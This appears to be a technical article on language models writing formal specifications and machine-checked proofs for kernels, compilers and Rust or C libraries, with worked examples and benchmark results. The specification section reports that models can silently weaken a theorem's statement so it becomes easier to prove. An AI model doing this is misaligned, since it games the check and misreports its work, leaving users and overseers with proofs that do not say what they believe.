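# Language models that write specifications and machine-checked proofs for systems code

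## What a machine-checked proof of systems code consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as a precise written specification requires. Its targets include systems code, meaning the kernels, hypervisors, drivers, file systems and cryptographic libraries that other software runs on. A kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode with unlimited access to the hardware, so one fault in it can compromise all the software that depends on it. To address this problem, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved a complete operating-system kernel correct, with a computer checking every step. The proof took several times as much labour as the kernel did, and language models have recently begun to do some of this kind of work.

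A verified program consists of ordinary code, a formal specification of what the code must do, and a proof that the code meets the specification. The proof is detailed enough for a program to check.

A tool must first translate the code into a mathematical object using a formal semantics, which defines what each construct of the programming language does to the machine's memory. The translated code and the specification together produce proof obligations, which are individual logical claims such as "this write stays inside the buffer". If the proof establishes all of them, the program meets its specification on every input that the specification allows.

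### One function, worked through

The C function below sets n bytes of memory, starting at the address buf, to the value v. The comments that start with `/*@` are annotations for the verifier, and the C compiler ignores them. The annotations use ACSL, the specification language of Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs.

```c
/*@ requires n >= 1;
    requires \valid(buf + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  buf[0 .. n-1];
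    ensures  \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> buf[k] == v;
*/
void fill(unsigned char *buf, size_t n, unsigned char v) {
  size_t i = 0;
  /*@ loop invariant i <= n;
      loop invariant \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> buf[k] == v;
      loop assigns i, buf[0 .. n-1];
      loop variant n - i;
  */
  while (i < n) {
    buf[i] = v;
    i = i + 1;
  }
}
```

The block above the function is its contract. The two `requires` lines form the precondition, which the caller must guarantee: n is at least 1, and the n bytes from buf onwards are memory that the program may write to. The `ensures` line is the postcondition: when the function returns, every byte from position 0 to position n−1 equals v. The `assigns` line is the frame condition, and it limits the function to changing those n bytes. (A function that copies from one buffer to another would also need a line about whether the two may overlap.)

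The frame condition is easy to leave out. In *Specification Examples*, Weber (2008) posted a nearly identical function, a loop that zeroes an array, to a Frama-C mailing list and reported that the tool proved it. The proof is valid for what the contract states, but the contract has no `assigns` line, so callers can conclude nothing from it about the rest of memory.

In simple cases, code without loops needs no annotation beyond a contract. A loop is harder because the number of passes depends on n. A verifier could write out the body once per pass, but Beckert notes in *Formal Specification and Verification* that 10,000 passes take 10,001 unwindings, and that an unknown number of passes requires some form of induction. The proof therefore uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. For fill, the invariant is that i is at most n and every byte before position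 i equals v.

The verifier uses a single pass through the loop to represent every pass. The tutorial *Functions and loops* explains that the tool gives each variable the loop modifies an arbitrary value and keeps only what the invariant states about it. The verifier makes three checks, which a companion chapter, *Invariants and loops*, calls establishment, preservation and exit.

**Entry.** When the program reaches the loop, i is 0. Since n cannot be negative, i ≤ n. There are no bytes before position 0, so the claim about them holds trivially.

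If the invariant and the loop condition i < n both hold before a pass, the invariant also holds after it. The pass writes v to buf[i] and adds one to i. The old i was less than n, so the new i is at most n. Every byte before the old i already equalled v, and the write did not change it. The byte at the old i has just received v, so every byte before the new i equals v. The write was also legal, because i < n puts buf[i] inside the region that the precondition makes available and the frame condition lets the function change.

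When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and i < n is false. Since i ≤ n, i must equal n. Substituting n for i in "every byte before position i equals v" gives the postcondition.

Proving that the loop stops is a separate obligation. The `loop variant` line is there for this purpose. It gives the quantity n − i, which decreases with every pass and never falls below zero.

If the invariant uses i < n instead of i ≤ n, the entry check still passes, given n ≥ 1, but the preservation check fails because the last pass takes i from n−1 to n. If the invariant keeps i ≤ n but omits the part about the bytes, both checks pass, but at exit it proves only that i = n, which implies nothing about the contents of the buffer. An invariant has to be strong enough to prove the property of interest and also to prove that each pass preserves the invariant. Frama-C's *Loop assigns, part 3* (2010) makes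 this point with a loop that advances the pointer instead of an index. The annotations lacked an invariant stating that the pointer only increases, so they did not rule out a pointer that had moved backwards.

A proof can pass even when some annotations are looser or stricter than necessary. The `loop assigns` line above permits changes to all n bytes from the first pass on, although after i passes the loop has changed only the first i. Frama-C's *Specification of loop assigns* (2010), which has its own version of fill, describes the same annotation as correct but an over-approximation. The precondition n ≥ 1 is stricter than necessary. The proof never uses it, because the loop correctly does nothing when n is 0. The precondition only restricts callers, and checkers don't reject a contract for being too strict.

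### Who finds the proof

With an automated verifier, a person or a model writes the annotations and the tool looks for the proof, so nobody writes out the three checks shown in the last few paragraphs. Frama-C's verifier component, WP, requires the Why3 platform and at least one external prover, such as Alt-Ergo, to settle the proof obligations, according to its manual.

The drawback of this convenience is that the tool gives little information about why a proof failed. In a question titled *unable to verify assign clause frama c*, a programmer describes a function that zeroes an array from the last element down to the first. WP produced eight goals, proved seven, and marked the remaining one "Unknown". That result can mean a bug in the code, a gap in the annotations, or a true claim that the solver could not prove. Here the code was correct, but no invariant set an upper bound on i, so the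 annotations did not rule out a[i] being beyond the end of the array.

The solver can also be the obstacle. A user named Steve wrote to the Frama-C mailing list about an assertion that he thought clearly followed from the loop invariant, but that he had never got the tool to prove. He wanted to tell a prover to apply the "for all k" statement to k = i. WP verified his function after another list member suggested different annotations.

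In a proof assistant, that instruction is an ordinary line of proof. The author writes the argument as a series of commands called tactics, and after each one the assistant displays what remains to be shown. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a small example from the seL4 kernel, whose proofs are written in the assistant Isabelle/HOL. The lemma is a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before the operation C, then Q holds after it. Here C swaps two capabilities (tokens that confer authority over kernel objects), and the lemma states that if the kernel has no dangling pointers before the swap, it has none afterwards.

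The human proof is three lines long. The first line uses a tactic to replace the operation's name with its definition, and Isabelle then displays the goal with the operation spelled out as a sequence of smaller ones. The second line works backwards through that sequence, using lemmas that others have already proved about the smaller operations, until Isabelle reports "No subgoals!". The third line closes the proof. When a proof fails, Isabelle gives a more specific reason than "Unknown". When He and colleagues gave the lemma to two language models, Isabelle rejected one attempt because it cited a fact that does not exist and the other because it left seven subgoals unproved.

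Verification tools also differ in what one has to trust. In an automated verifier, a bug in the solver or in the program that generates the proof obligations can let a false claim through. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains that Isabelle's soundness depends on a small proof kernel. Isabelle can also export proofs for an independent checker. Coq (now Rocq) works similarly, in that its tactics, however elaborate, can only produce a proof that a small checker then examines.

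Some projects combine interactive and automatic proof. Klein and colleagues extended the seL4 proof from the C source to the compiled binary by passing proof obligations to automatic solvers, and they concede that the result is, strictly speaking, no longer a single theorem in Isabelle.

Proof assistants also let authors postpone proofs. In Isabelle, an author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Isabelle will accept the theorem without proof and continue. The project history on the seL4 website dates the completion of the correctness proof to 29 July 2009, when the team removed the last "sorry".

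### From one function to a kernel

Function contracts alone do not state what a kernel does as a whole, so Klein and colleagues used refinement, a proof that a simpler abstract model allows every behaviour of the code. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any runnable thread or the idle thread. A more detailed model, the executable specification, narrows this to a search through priority queues, and the C code implements that search with pointers and structs.

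To prove refinement, one defines a relation between concrete and abstract states and shows that each step of the concrete system has a matching abstract step that preserves the relation. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. One can then often prove further properties of the kernel on the abstract model, and they also hold for the C code.

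Pointers make it harder to prove that a write leaves other data unchanged. The preservation check for fill assumed that writing to buf[i] does not change i or n. This is easy to guarantee for local variables, and the seL4 team did so by banning C's address-of operator on them. In code full of linked structures, proofs repeatedly need the frame condition, which states that nothing else changed. Separation logic builds this condition into its notation. Each assertion owns particular pieces of memory, a special connective joins assertions that own disjoint pieces, and code may touch only what its precondition owns. In Software Foundations' *Verif_sumarray*, a textbook chapter on verifying C in Rocq, the contract has a separate clause for such assertions, with a single entry that places a data structure at address a. A contract for fill in this style would take ownership of n bytes at buf and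 return ownership of the same n bytes, each equal to v, which already includes the frame condition. Ownership also simplifies reasoning about concurrent code, since threads that own disjoint memory cannot interfere with one another.

Unsafe code is code whose memory safety the compiler does not guarantee. It includes all C and assembly, as well as Rust blocks marked `unsafe`. A proof about unsafe code has to establish memory safety itself. For each pointer access, the seL4 tools generate an obligation to prove that the pointer is non-null and properly aligned, and most of these obligations are easy to prove. Klein and colleagues also had to prove that kernel objects do not overlap and that references lead to objects of the right type. They note that a type-safe language could have covered part of this.

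Every proof depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that nobody has proved but that must be correct for the proof to hold of the real system. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating computer systems. In 2009, seL4's trusted computing base included the C compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, cache management and the hardware. The later proof about the binary removed the compiler from that list.

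### What proofs cost before language models

The kernel that Klein and colleagues verified has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. The proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries and generated proofs. It covered 7,500 of the lines of C because the boot code was left for later, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel.

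Figures for the labour behind seL4 vary because they cover different work. The work specific to seL4 took eleven person-years, almost all of it on the two refinement proofs (eight for the first, three for the second). Adding some nine years spent on general frameworks, proof tools and libraries that a later project could reuse brings the total to about 20. Designing and writing the kernel itself took another 2.2. Trustworthy Systems gives a figure of 25 for design, documentation, implementation and verification together. Slides by Heiser (2009), one of the kernel's designers, split the 25 into 12 for verifying the kernel, 10 for the frameworks and most of the rest for design. The figures in the 2014 paper add up to 22.7. Toby (2015), a member of the team, wrote on the project's mailing list that people often quoted the 25 around 2012, but that the 2014 paper is the authority.

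Invariants took 80 per cent of the work on the first refinement proof. These are statements about the whole kernel's data that every operation has to preserve, and the team proved more than 150 of them. In 2014 Klein and colleagues put the total cost at $362 per line of code, compared with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a conventional security certification that gives less assurance. They expected a second kernel to need only six person-years of proof.

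The other landmark is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years of work. The compilation algorithms make up 14 per cent of those lines, the language definitions 10 per cent, and the correctness proof the remaining 76. Other sources give larger figures because the project kept growing. Leroy's 2011 talk *Verifying a compiler* gives 50,000 lines and four person-years, and Hasp Project's course slides, *Formal Verification of Compilers*, give about 100,000 lines and six person-years as of 2018.

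### Why the task suits a fallible generator

The abstract specification of seL4 took four person-months to write, and the proofs took eleven person-years. Most of that labour therefore went into the part that a machine can check. A model can get this part wrong any number of times without harm, because a bad proof only uses some computing time and produces an error message that helps with the next attempt. The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), whose author had a model write a long compiler proof in about four days, describes this cycle of attempts and error messages running unattended overnight. According to the essay, the user has to trust the proof checker and the specification, but nobody has to trust the model or read the proof.

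A proof does not protect against mistakes in the specification. In the fill example, the proof would still succeed if the postcondition and invariant both had 0 < k instead of 0 <= k and the loop started at i = 1. At entry, i ≤ n would become 1 ≤ n, which follows from the precondition that was previously unused. The preservation and exit checks would succeed as before, but the function would never set the first byte.

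Both people and models can make that slip. The essay also warns, from experience, that models can silently weaken the statement of a theorem to make it easier to prove. More proof cannot remove the problem altogether. Klein and colleagues observe that one can prove a specification has particular properties people want, but that "the right system" is an idea in somebody's head, not a formal object. People therefore still have to read and test the specification. For fill that means four lines, while the abstract specification for seL4 ran to 4,900 lines of Isabelle, about a third of the size of the C code when expressed in the same notation.

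## Choosing the property, the form of the code and the tool

How much specification people have to read depends first on the property they want to prove. Proving the absence of crashes and memory errors requires the least reading, because the language definition already lists the forbidden operations, such as reading outside a buffer, following a null pointer or using uninitialised memory. Rust's term for such operations is undefined behaviour. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for Rust that looks for many of them without any annotation. The checker also looks for panics, which are controlled aborts that occur when, for example, an array index is out of range.

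Functional correctness means that the code computes the right result, so somebody has to write down what the right result is. Delmas and colleagues work through a function from Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The contract they prove guarantees only that the result is positive. They would have liked it to guarantee that the result divides both inputs, but the solver could not derive this at the end of the loop. A function that always returned 1 would satisfy either contract, because neither requires the result to be the greatest common divisor. People may also disagree about what to include. *Lessons Learned So Far From Verifying the Rust Standard Library (work-in-progress)* (2025) notes that there is no real consensus on the scope of functional correctness for that library.

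Isolation means that one program or virtual machine cannot read, change or use up what belongs to another. It concerns every sequence of calls the parties might make, so a contract for a single function cannot express it. The seL4 team proved isolation on the kernel's abstract model and used refinement to extend the result to the C code. Narrower versions take less work to check. Firecracker's developers used Kani to check that a guest machine cannot exceed its input/output bandwidth in any one-second interval. They replaced the system clock with arbitrary times that never run backwards, and Kani found a rounding error that let a guest exceed its budget by up to 0.01 per cent.

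Progress, or liveness, means that something eventually happens: a loop ends, or a waiting thread gets its turn. Proving that a function is correct whenever it returns does not prove that it returns. For loops, Kani accepts a decreasing quantity like the one in the fill example, but it leaves the termination of recursive functions to the user. It does not model threads, so it cannot check for deadlock or starvation. The properties in this section are ordered by the effort they usually take to prove, but a harder property need not imply an easier one.

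### Five ways to present the code to a checker

Most tools work on the source as its developers wrote it, with text added by people or models. The preprint *Kani* (2026) compares how much text two tools needed. Case studies in Verus, a verifier for Rust, needed about five lines of proof per line of code (31,000 for 6,100). A 9,500-line time library needed 125 contract annotations and 153 harnesses in Kani, where a harness is a short test function that calls the code with arbitrary inputs. The projects and properties differ, so these figures show how much the amount of added text can vary, but little about which tool is better. *VeruSAGE*, a study of language models on Verus proofs, draws 849 tasks from eight verified systems.

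Translating the source into a proof assistant lets the proof use the assistant's mathematical libraries and small proof checker, but the translator must be correct and support every language feature in the code. A proof about compiled machine code removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, as it did for seL4, and handles both C and assembly. However, it has to work without the types and variable names that compilation discards. Xv6, a small teaching kernel, also has a machine-code proof. Writing new code inside a proof assistant and exporting it to an ordinary language makes proof easier, but doesn't help verify an existing driver.

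| Form of the code | Tools | Unsafe code | What stays trusted, besides the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source with contracts and invariants | Frama-C/WP for C; Verus, VeriFast and RefinedRust for Rust | VeriFast and RefinedRust accept raw pointers; Verus accepts some unsafe constructs | Compiler, verifier and solver; for RefinedRust, the Rocq checker and a formal model of Rust |
| Source with harnesses, for a model checker | CBMC and ESBMC for C; Kani for Rust | Accepted, but Kani does not check pointer-aliasing rules or data races | Compiler, model checker, solver, and the assumptions in the harness |
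| Source translated into a proof assistant | Aeneas or Hax, with Lean | Aeneas excludes it | Translator, Rust compiler, proof checker |
| Compiled machine code | The seL4 binary proof; the xv6 proof | No distinction, since machine code has no safe subset | Model of the processor, the hardware, and the proof tools |
| New code written in a proof assistant | Rocq with an export tool such as Crane | None in the proved part | Export tool, target compiler, and any hand-written code around the core |

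### Bounded model checking and BMC-Agent

A bounded model checker needs no loop invariant. It copies out each loop body a fixed number of times, k, and uses a solver to look for an input that makes a check fail in the resulting loop-free program. The user gets any such input as a counterexample. If there is none, the result covers only runs of up to k passes through each loop, so the checker can miss a write outside the buffer on pass k + 1.

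To guard against this, Kani adds a check after the last copy that the loop has stopped. If the check passes for all inputs, no run goes past the bound and the proof is complete. The loop for the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers never needs more than 93 passes, so Delmas and colleagues set the bound to 94, but the solver did not finish within an hour. With a loop invariant in place of the copies, verifying the weaker contract took 0.54 seconds. A user can also make the check pass by having the harness assume small inputs, but the proof then covers only those inputs.

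*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, which uses language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6) to prepare the work for bounded model checkers. One agent infers a contract for each function from its body and call sites. Another chooses the bound, the time limit and which checks to enable. CBMC, ESBMC or Kani then checks each function separately, usually replacing the functions it calls with their contracts.

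The worked example is a function that assembles a number from the four bytes at address p. The agent first proposes the precondition that p is not null, and CBMC returns a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are readable. No caller in the program passes such a pointer, so the agent tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes. CBMC then proves the function safe.

This step is risky because a strict enough precondition removes any counterexample, including one that reveals a real bug. BMC-Agent therefore has a solver check that the callers it has observed satisfy the new precondition. During 611 rounds of refinement on one operating system, this check rejected 95 proposals. It does not cover callers outside the program, which could still pass the function a short buffer.

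Sun and colleagues measured bug-finding on 29 Linux driver tasks, each with an error location that some input reaches. CBMC alone reached the error location in 10 tasks. BMC-Agent, using the same CBMC, reached it in 18, including those 10. On 27 tasks from an Amazon C library that CBMC already handled well, the two scored the same. The agents helped by dividing up programs that were too large for a single query.

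On VibeOS, a 15,000-line operating system written with substantial help from language models, BMC-Agent reported 43 candidate bugs in 600 functions, at an estimated cost of $90. Manual review confirmed 21 of them. FM-Agent, which uses a language model for the reasoning that BMC-Agent leaves to a solver, reported 120 candidates, of which 20 were real. Six of those 20 were cases where a function didn't behave as its callers expected, such as a sound driver returning success after a write had failed. BMC-Agent had no confirmed bugs of that kind, and its findings were mostly arithmetic and memory errors.

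A model also judges whether each counterexample could arise in the deployed system, and its answer guides the repair of contracts. When Sun and colleagues removed that step on a sample of 47 functions, confirmed bugs fell from eleven to one. The solver's verdicts are reliable within their bounds, but the number of real bugs found depends heavily on the model's judgement.

Sun and colleagues submitted 42 fixes to Linux, and maintainers merged 14 of them. Manual review confirmed 68 defects in eleven other mature projects. Many functions were reported as "verified clean", including decoders in the OpenSSL cryptographic library. That verdict holds only up to the bound and for the checks the agent enabled, and it assumes a contract that the agent wrote.

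### From production Rust to Lean

Proofs in Lean have no such bound. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) report on eight pieces of mostly cryptographic code. Six come from Plonky3, a Rust toolkit for building cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly. A tool called Charon reads the Rust compiler's internal version of the program, and Aeneas turns it into Lean functions that contain no pointers. The result of each function is a value, a panic or non-termination. For some targets they used Hax, an alternative translator.

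Aeneas can drop the pointers because it relies on Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that stops one piece of safe code from changing data while another is using it. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* says that the company's pipeline leaves memory safety to Rust and focuses on proving functional correctness. In the most ambitious case, Klaus and colleagues proved that 13 arithmetic operations in Plonky3 never overflow and together compute exactly what a library of formalised cryptography defines, given limits on the inputs. Aeneas could not translate the production function, which works for many number types, so they rewrote its core for 64-bit integers. They describe the rewrite as equivalent to the original, but the Lean proof covers only the rewrite.

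Two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, search for Lean proofs, and Lean checks whatever they find. Aleph proved two theorems about a function that decides how far each round of a Plonky3 protocol shrinks the problem. One is that the result never exceeds a set maximum, and the other is that it never overshoots the final size. As published, the second covers only calls with no further input waiting to join. Klaus and colleagues stated six theorems about this function in all, and the other four still contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. They admit that this is little data. In their experience, the provers handled case distinctions, linear arithmetic and boilerplate from the translation well, but people still had to find the loop invariants and choose the specifications.

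*Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) applies the pipeline to Binder, the kernel driver through which Android apps talk to system services. Klaus first asked Binder's maintainer what was worth proving, and the maintainer named two properties. The driver must never panic on input from a user program, and its cleanup must exactly match the objects it has translated. The first is among the easier properties to prove, but it matters because any app that can trigger a kernel panic can bring down the device.

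The code that parses incoming bytes uses a union, a block of memory that a program can read as any of several types. Charon processed the code, but Aeneas does not support unions and produced no Lean output. Klaus replaced the union with a 40-byte array and functions that read at fixed positions, and added compile-time checks that the positions match the kernel's data layout. She proved that for every possible input the parser returns either a valid object or an error code. The proof assumes one axiom about the sizes of types. The cleanup property and the rest of a transaction's path through the driver remain unproved.

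Klaus also ran all 92,000 lines of the kernel's Rust through Charon, the extraction stage, and found no language feature that stopped it. This is only somewhat encouraging, because Binder's parser got through Charon too. She lists four high-value targets that handle untrusted input, including Binder, and all four contain the same kind of union.

### An interpreter exported from Rocq

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an agent write new code in Rocq, which avoided translation from Rust or C. They gave it the requirements for 47 instructions, taken from the RISC-V processor manual, and asked for an interpreter, a program that imitates the processor. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the instructions as pure functions, whose output depends only on their input. It left effects such as input and output to a small layer of C++.

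For each instruction, the agent wrote a function, the properties the function should have, and the proofs. One instruction, JALR, jumps to an address computed from a register and saves the address of the following instruction. Its properties are that the saved address is correct, that the jump goes to the computed address with its last bit cleared, and that memory and all other registers do not change.

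The agent finished within 30 minutes, without human help, and produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them properties and proofs. Crane, which Fang and Xiong assume to be correct, exported this as 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 unverified lines. The assumption matters because integers in Rocq have no upper limit but the exported program uses 64-bit ones, so the two agree only while every intermediate value fits in 64 bits.

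The finished program passed 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on 98.2 million machine-generated inputs without a crash or a hang. Neither result is strong evidence that the specification is right. An instruction can compute the wrong number without causing a crash or a hang. A model wrote the tests, the specification and the code, so a single misreading of the manual could appear in all three, and nobody reviewed the specification during the run.

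Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, an automated verifier, and the agent ran out of time with 2,070 lines and no complete proof. When Dafny's solver timed out, its output didn't show why, so the agent kept guessing, whereas Rocq displayed the remaining goal. They conclude that Rocq suits agents better. The explanation is plausible, but one run with each tool and a 30-minute limit is weak evidence for it.

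### Raw pointers and the Rust standard library

Unsafe blocks often limit which tools can verify existing Rust code. *Corten* (2026) lists Kani, Verus and RefinedRust as accepting unsafe code and Aeneas as excluding it. Of the four, only Verus handles concurrency. Verus requires permissions for unsafe operations that exist only for the proof, and *KaPilot* (2026), which uses language models to write specifications for Kani, describes Verus's support for unsafe code as limited. RefinedRust gives the strongest evidence, a proof that Rocq checks, but difficult cases need manual work. Prusti, another Rust verifier, mainly targets safe code and is still a prototype according to *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026).

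The largest test of these tools is a public contest, open since November 2024, to prove the Rust standard library free of undefined behaviour. Cook, Delmas and colleagues, in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, count 33,955 functions in the library, about 7,500 of them unsafe. In fifteen months, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, and then progress levelled off. The organisers responded with Autoharness, a program that uses no language model and generates a harness for every function whose inputs Kani can construct. It produced 16,748 harnesses, of which 11,970 passed.

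That is about 35 per cent of the library, but the passes differ in value. Most of them, 10,194, are for safe functions that contain no unsafe block, though Kani also follows their calls into any unsafe code. A further 970 are for safe functions that wrap unsafe code directly. Only 806 are for unsafe functions, and 622 of those functions have no contract. A function in this last group may be harmless for every input, or it may be dangerous in a way Kani does not check, such as by breaking the aliasing rules. Cook and colleagues say that a person or another tool has to find out which. Counting the manual harnesses, 989 functions, about 3 per cent of the library, have a proof against a contract.

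VeriFast, which uses separation logic, covered a small amount of code in more depth. Its proof of the linked-list module covers 19 functions directly, for lists of any length, and implies the safety of five more. The proof required small changes to the code, so a separate tool checks that the changed version allows every behaviour of the original. VeriFast does not yet check all the aliasing rules either.

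The campaign has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability, which Cook and colleagues credit to the library's existing tests. It did find an incorrect vector-shift operation, missing `unsafe` markers and wrong safety comments. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) reports four tools in regular use and four more under review. The programme for the September conference RustConf (2026) still gave the total as over 11,000 functions. Autoharness skips 9,635 generic functions, which work for many types. Nobody has solved the challenges on atomic operations and on `Arc`, the pointer type that threads use to share data.

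Language models have played only a small part so far. Programmers usually record what an unsafe function requires in an English comment marked SAFETY, and Cook and colleagues have tried using a model to turn these comments into contracts. They call the work preliminary and have not yet measured how often the model's contracts are correct. A person has to review each contract before it is added.

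## Writing the specification of a system and testing it

A system-level specification has to describe what a whole kernel, library or protocol does for its users, whereas a SAFETY comment describes one function. Often nobody has written that system-level description down, even in English. *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that existing software builds on decades of undocumented knowledge, some of it in email chains. A model that writes a specification therefore has to start from whatever exists: documentation, source code, tests, or an older program that already does the job.

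### Kernel specifications from English and C

*OSVBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models write kernel specifications from an English description and C code. It uses Hyperkernel, a research kernel whose specification has two levels. The state-machine specification gives the exact effect of each system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel. The declarative specification lists properties that should always hold. For example, a process's child count should equal the number of processes that have it as their parent. A verifier built on the solver Z3 proves that the code refines the state machine and that the state machine satisfies the declarative properties. OSVBench supplies the declarative specification, and the model writes the state-machine specification of one system call.

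The benchmark has 245 tasks, drawn from 49 system calls. In each one the model receives a correct description of the call, C code that may contain up to five injected bugs, the assumptions behind the proof, and a list of the classes and functions that the specification may use. The prompt also contains five solved examples and runs to between 20,000 and 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The answer is a Python function from the kernel's old state to its new one. For the call that closes a file, a simplified version looks like this:

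```python
def close(old, pid, fd):
    allowed = (valid(pid) and valid(fd)
               and (is_current(old, pid) or has_exited(old, pid))
               and is_open(old, pid, fd))
    new = old.copy()
    f = new.table[pid][fd]
    new.table[pid][fd] = NONE
    new.open_count[pid] -= 1
    new.files[f].references -= 1
    if new.files[f].references == 0:
        clear(new.files[f])
    return new if allowed else old
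```

The line `new = old.copy()` serves as a frame condition, since anything the later lines don't change must stay the same. The last line covers failure by requiring the call to change nothing if any condition is false.

Li and colleagues graded each specification by running the verifier on a set of kernels with known bugs. They counted a specification as correct only if it exposed the same inconsistencies in every kernel as an expert-written reference specification. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro did best of the twelve models, with 55 per cent correct at the first attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 45 per cent, GPT-4o 39 and o1 24.

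More than half of o1's specifications failed to run, as did 22 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so they never reached the verifier's comparison. In one such case, the C code looked up a device number stored with a memory page, and the language model copied that lookup into the specification instead of following the definitions in its prompt. The formal model of the kernel has no field for that number and records the page's owner in a different way.

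Specifications that ran but were wrong are a bigger danger, since no error message reveals them. In one example, the description said that a call must refuse any request for write permission, but the C code contained an injected bug and the model wrote an incorrect condition into the specification. If a model copies a bug from the code into the specification, the proof succeeds and the buggy code counts as verified. The scores suggest that faulty code misleads models to some extent. Doubao got 63 per cent right when the code was correct and between 41 and 53 per cent when it had a bug, depending on the type of bug. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was smaller.

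Li and colleagues showed two of the models the verifier's error messages and asked for a repair, but neither model fixed more than 17 per cent of its failed specifications of either kind in the first round. The solved examples helped far more. Without them, none of the models they tried produced a correct specification, so in a new project a person would probably have to write the first few by hand.

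These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. More recent evidence is indirect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known logic bugs in older versions of SQLite, zstd and two other projects. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, and the rule is often only implicit in the code. Claude Mythos 5 had to work out the rules from the source. It found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by writing informal correctness proofs. When the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke, it found 20 by review and all 21 by proof.

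Part of that jump must come from the hint, because a rule chosen from a known bug also shows the model where to look. Still, the jump fits the view that the model could reason about a rule more reliably than it could guess the rule. Guessing is improving too. In the code review without hints, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 bugs and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory explains some of this improvement, since the newest models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Spotting one broken rule is a smaller task than stating all the rules formally, so I would not read these numbers as a success rate for writing specifications.

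### Fuzz tests restated as theorems

Many libraries already have something close to a formal specification in their fuzz tests. A fuzz test has an entry point, which is a short function that passes arbitrary bytes to the library, and a fuzzer, which runs that function on a very large number of inputs and watches for crashes. An entry point for fill might look like this:

```c
void test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
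  if (size < 2) return;
  size_t n = size - 1;
  uint8_t *buf = malloc(n);
  if (buf == NULL) return;
  fill(buf, n, data[0]);
  assert(buf[n-1] == data[0]);
  free(buf);
}
```

A fuzzer can show that this function ends normally on the inputs it has tried, while the corresponding theorem covers every input up to some size. The entry point shows how to call the library, so nobody has to invent a precondition. The assertion adds a small functional correctness requirement, here on the last byte of the buffer. Without it, the theorem would also hold for a version of `fill` that does nothing.

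Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied this idea to 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software. Claude turned the fuzz tests into formal specifications and wrote proofs, which Rocq checked. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the results as proofs of security properties in the libraries' compiled code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on inputs smaller than 64 MB.

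*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totaling 180 million lines, or roughly 750,000 for each entry point. The average proof for an entry point is longer than the entire seL4 proof, which established a much stronger property. Proofs about machine code tend to be long, and when a model writes them and a program checks them, their length is a poor measure of the human effort involved.

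Trying to prove the theorems also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. The news site RBC-Ukraine lists several of them. In one library, a counter could drop below zero and cause a write outside the buffer during decompression. An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB with more than 2 GB of memory available, a combination that a fuzzer is unlikely to try. Another bug, an out-of-bounds read, depended on the order of operations on file descriptors. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

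The guarantee has the same form for all 239 entry points, which makes it easy to review but limits what it can cover. For example, a function that checks digital signatures could accept every forgery and still exit normally. The theorem doesn't cover functions that no entry point calls. The proofs also apply only to single-threaded, statically linked programs (those with all their library code built in) running on RISC-V in a model of Linux. Most people run these libraries on other processors, which need different machine code, so the theorem doesn't apply to their binaries, although they still benefit from bugs fixed in the source.

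### An existing program as the specification

When a new program should behave exactly like an old one, the old program can serve as the specification. This works for translation to another language, optimisation and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Theorem's *lf-lean* applies the idea to translating *Logical Foundations*, the first volume of the Software Foundations textbooks, from Rocq to Lean. The volume contains 1,276 definitions and theorem statements.

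Theorem wrote a program called rocq-dove that reads any Rocq source and produces the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. A model then translates the source into Lean. Another tool imports the translation into Rocq so that both versions are in one language, and the model proves that they are equivalent. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the generated theorem, and that it uses no unsupported assumptions.

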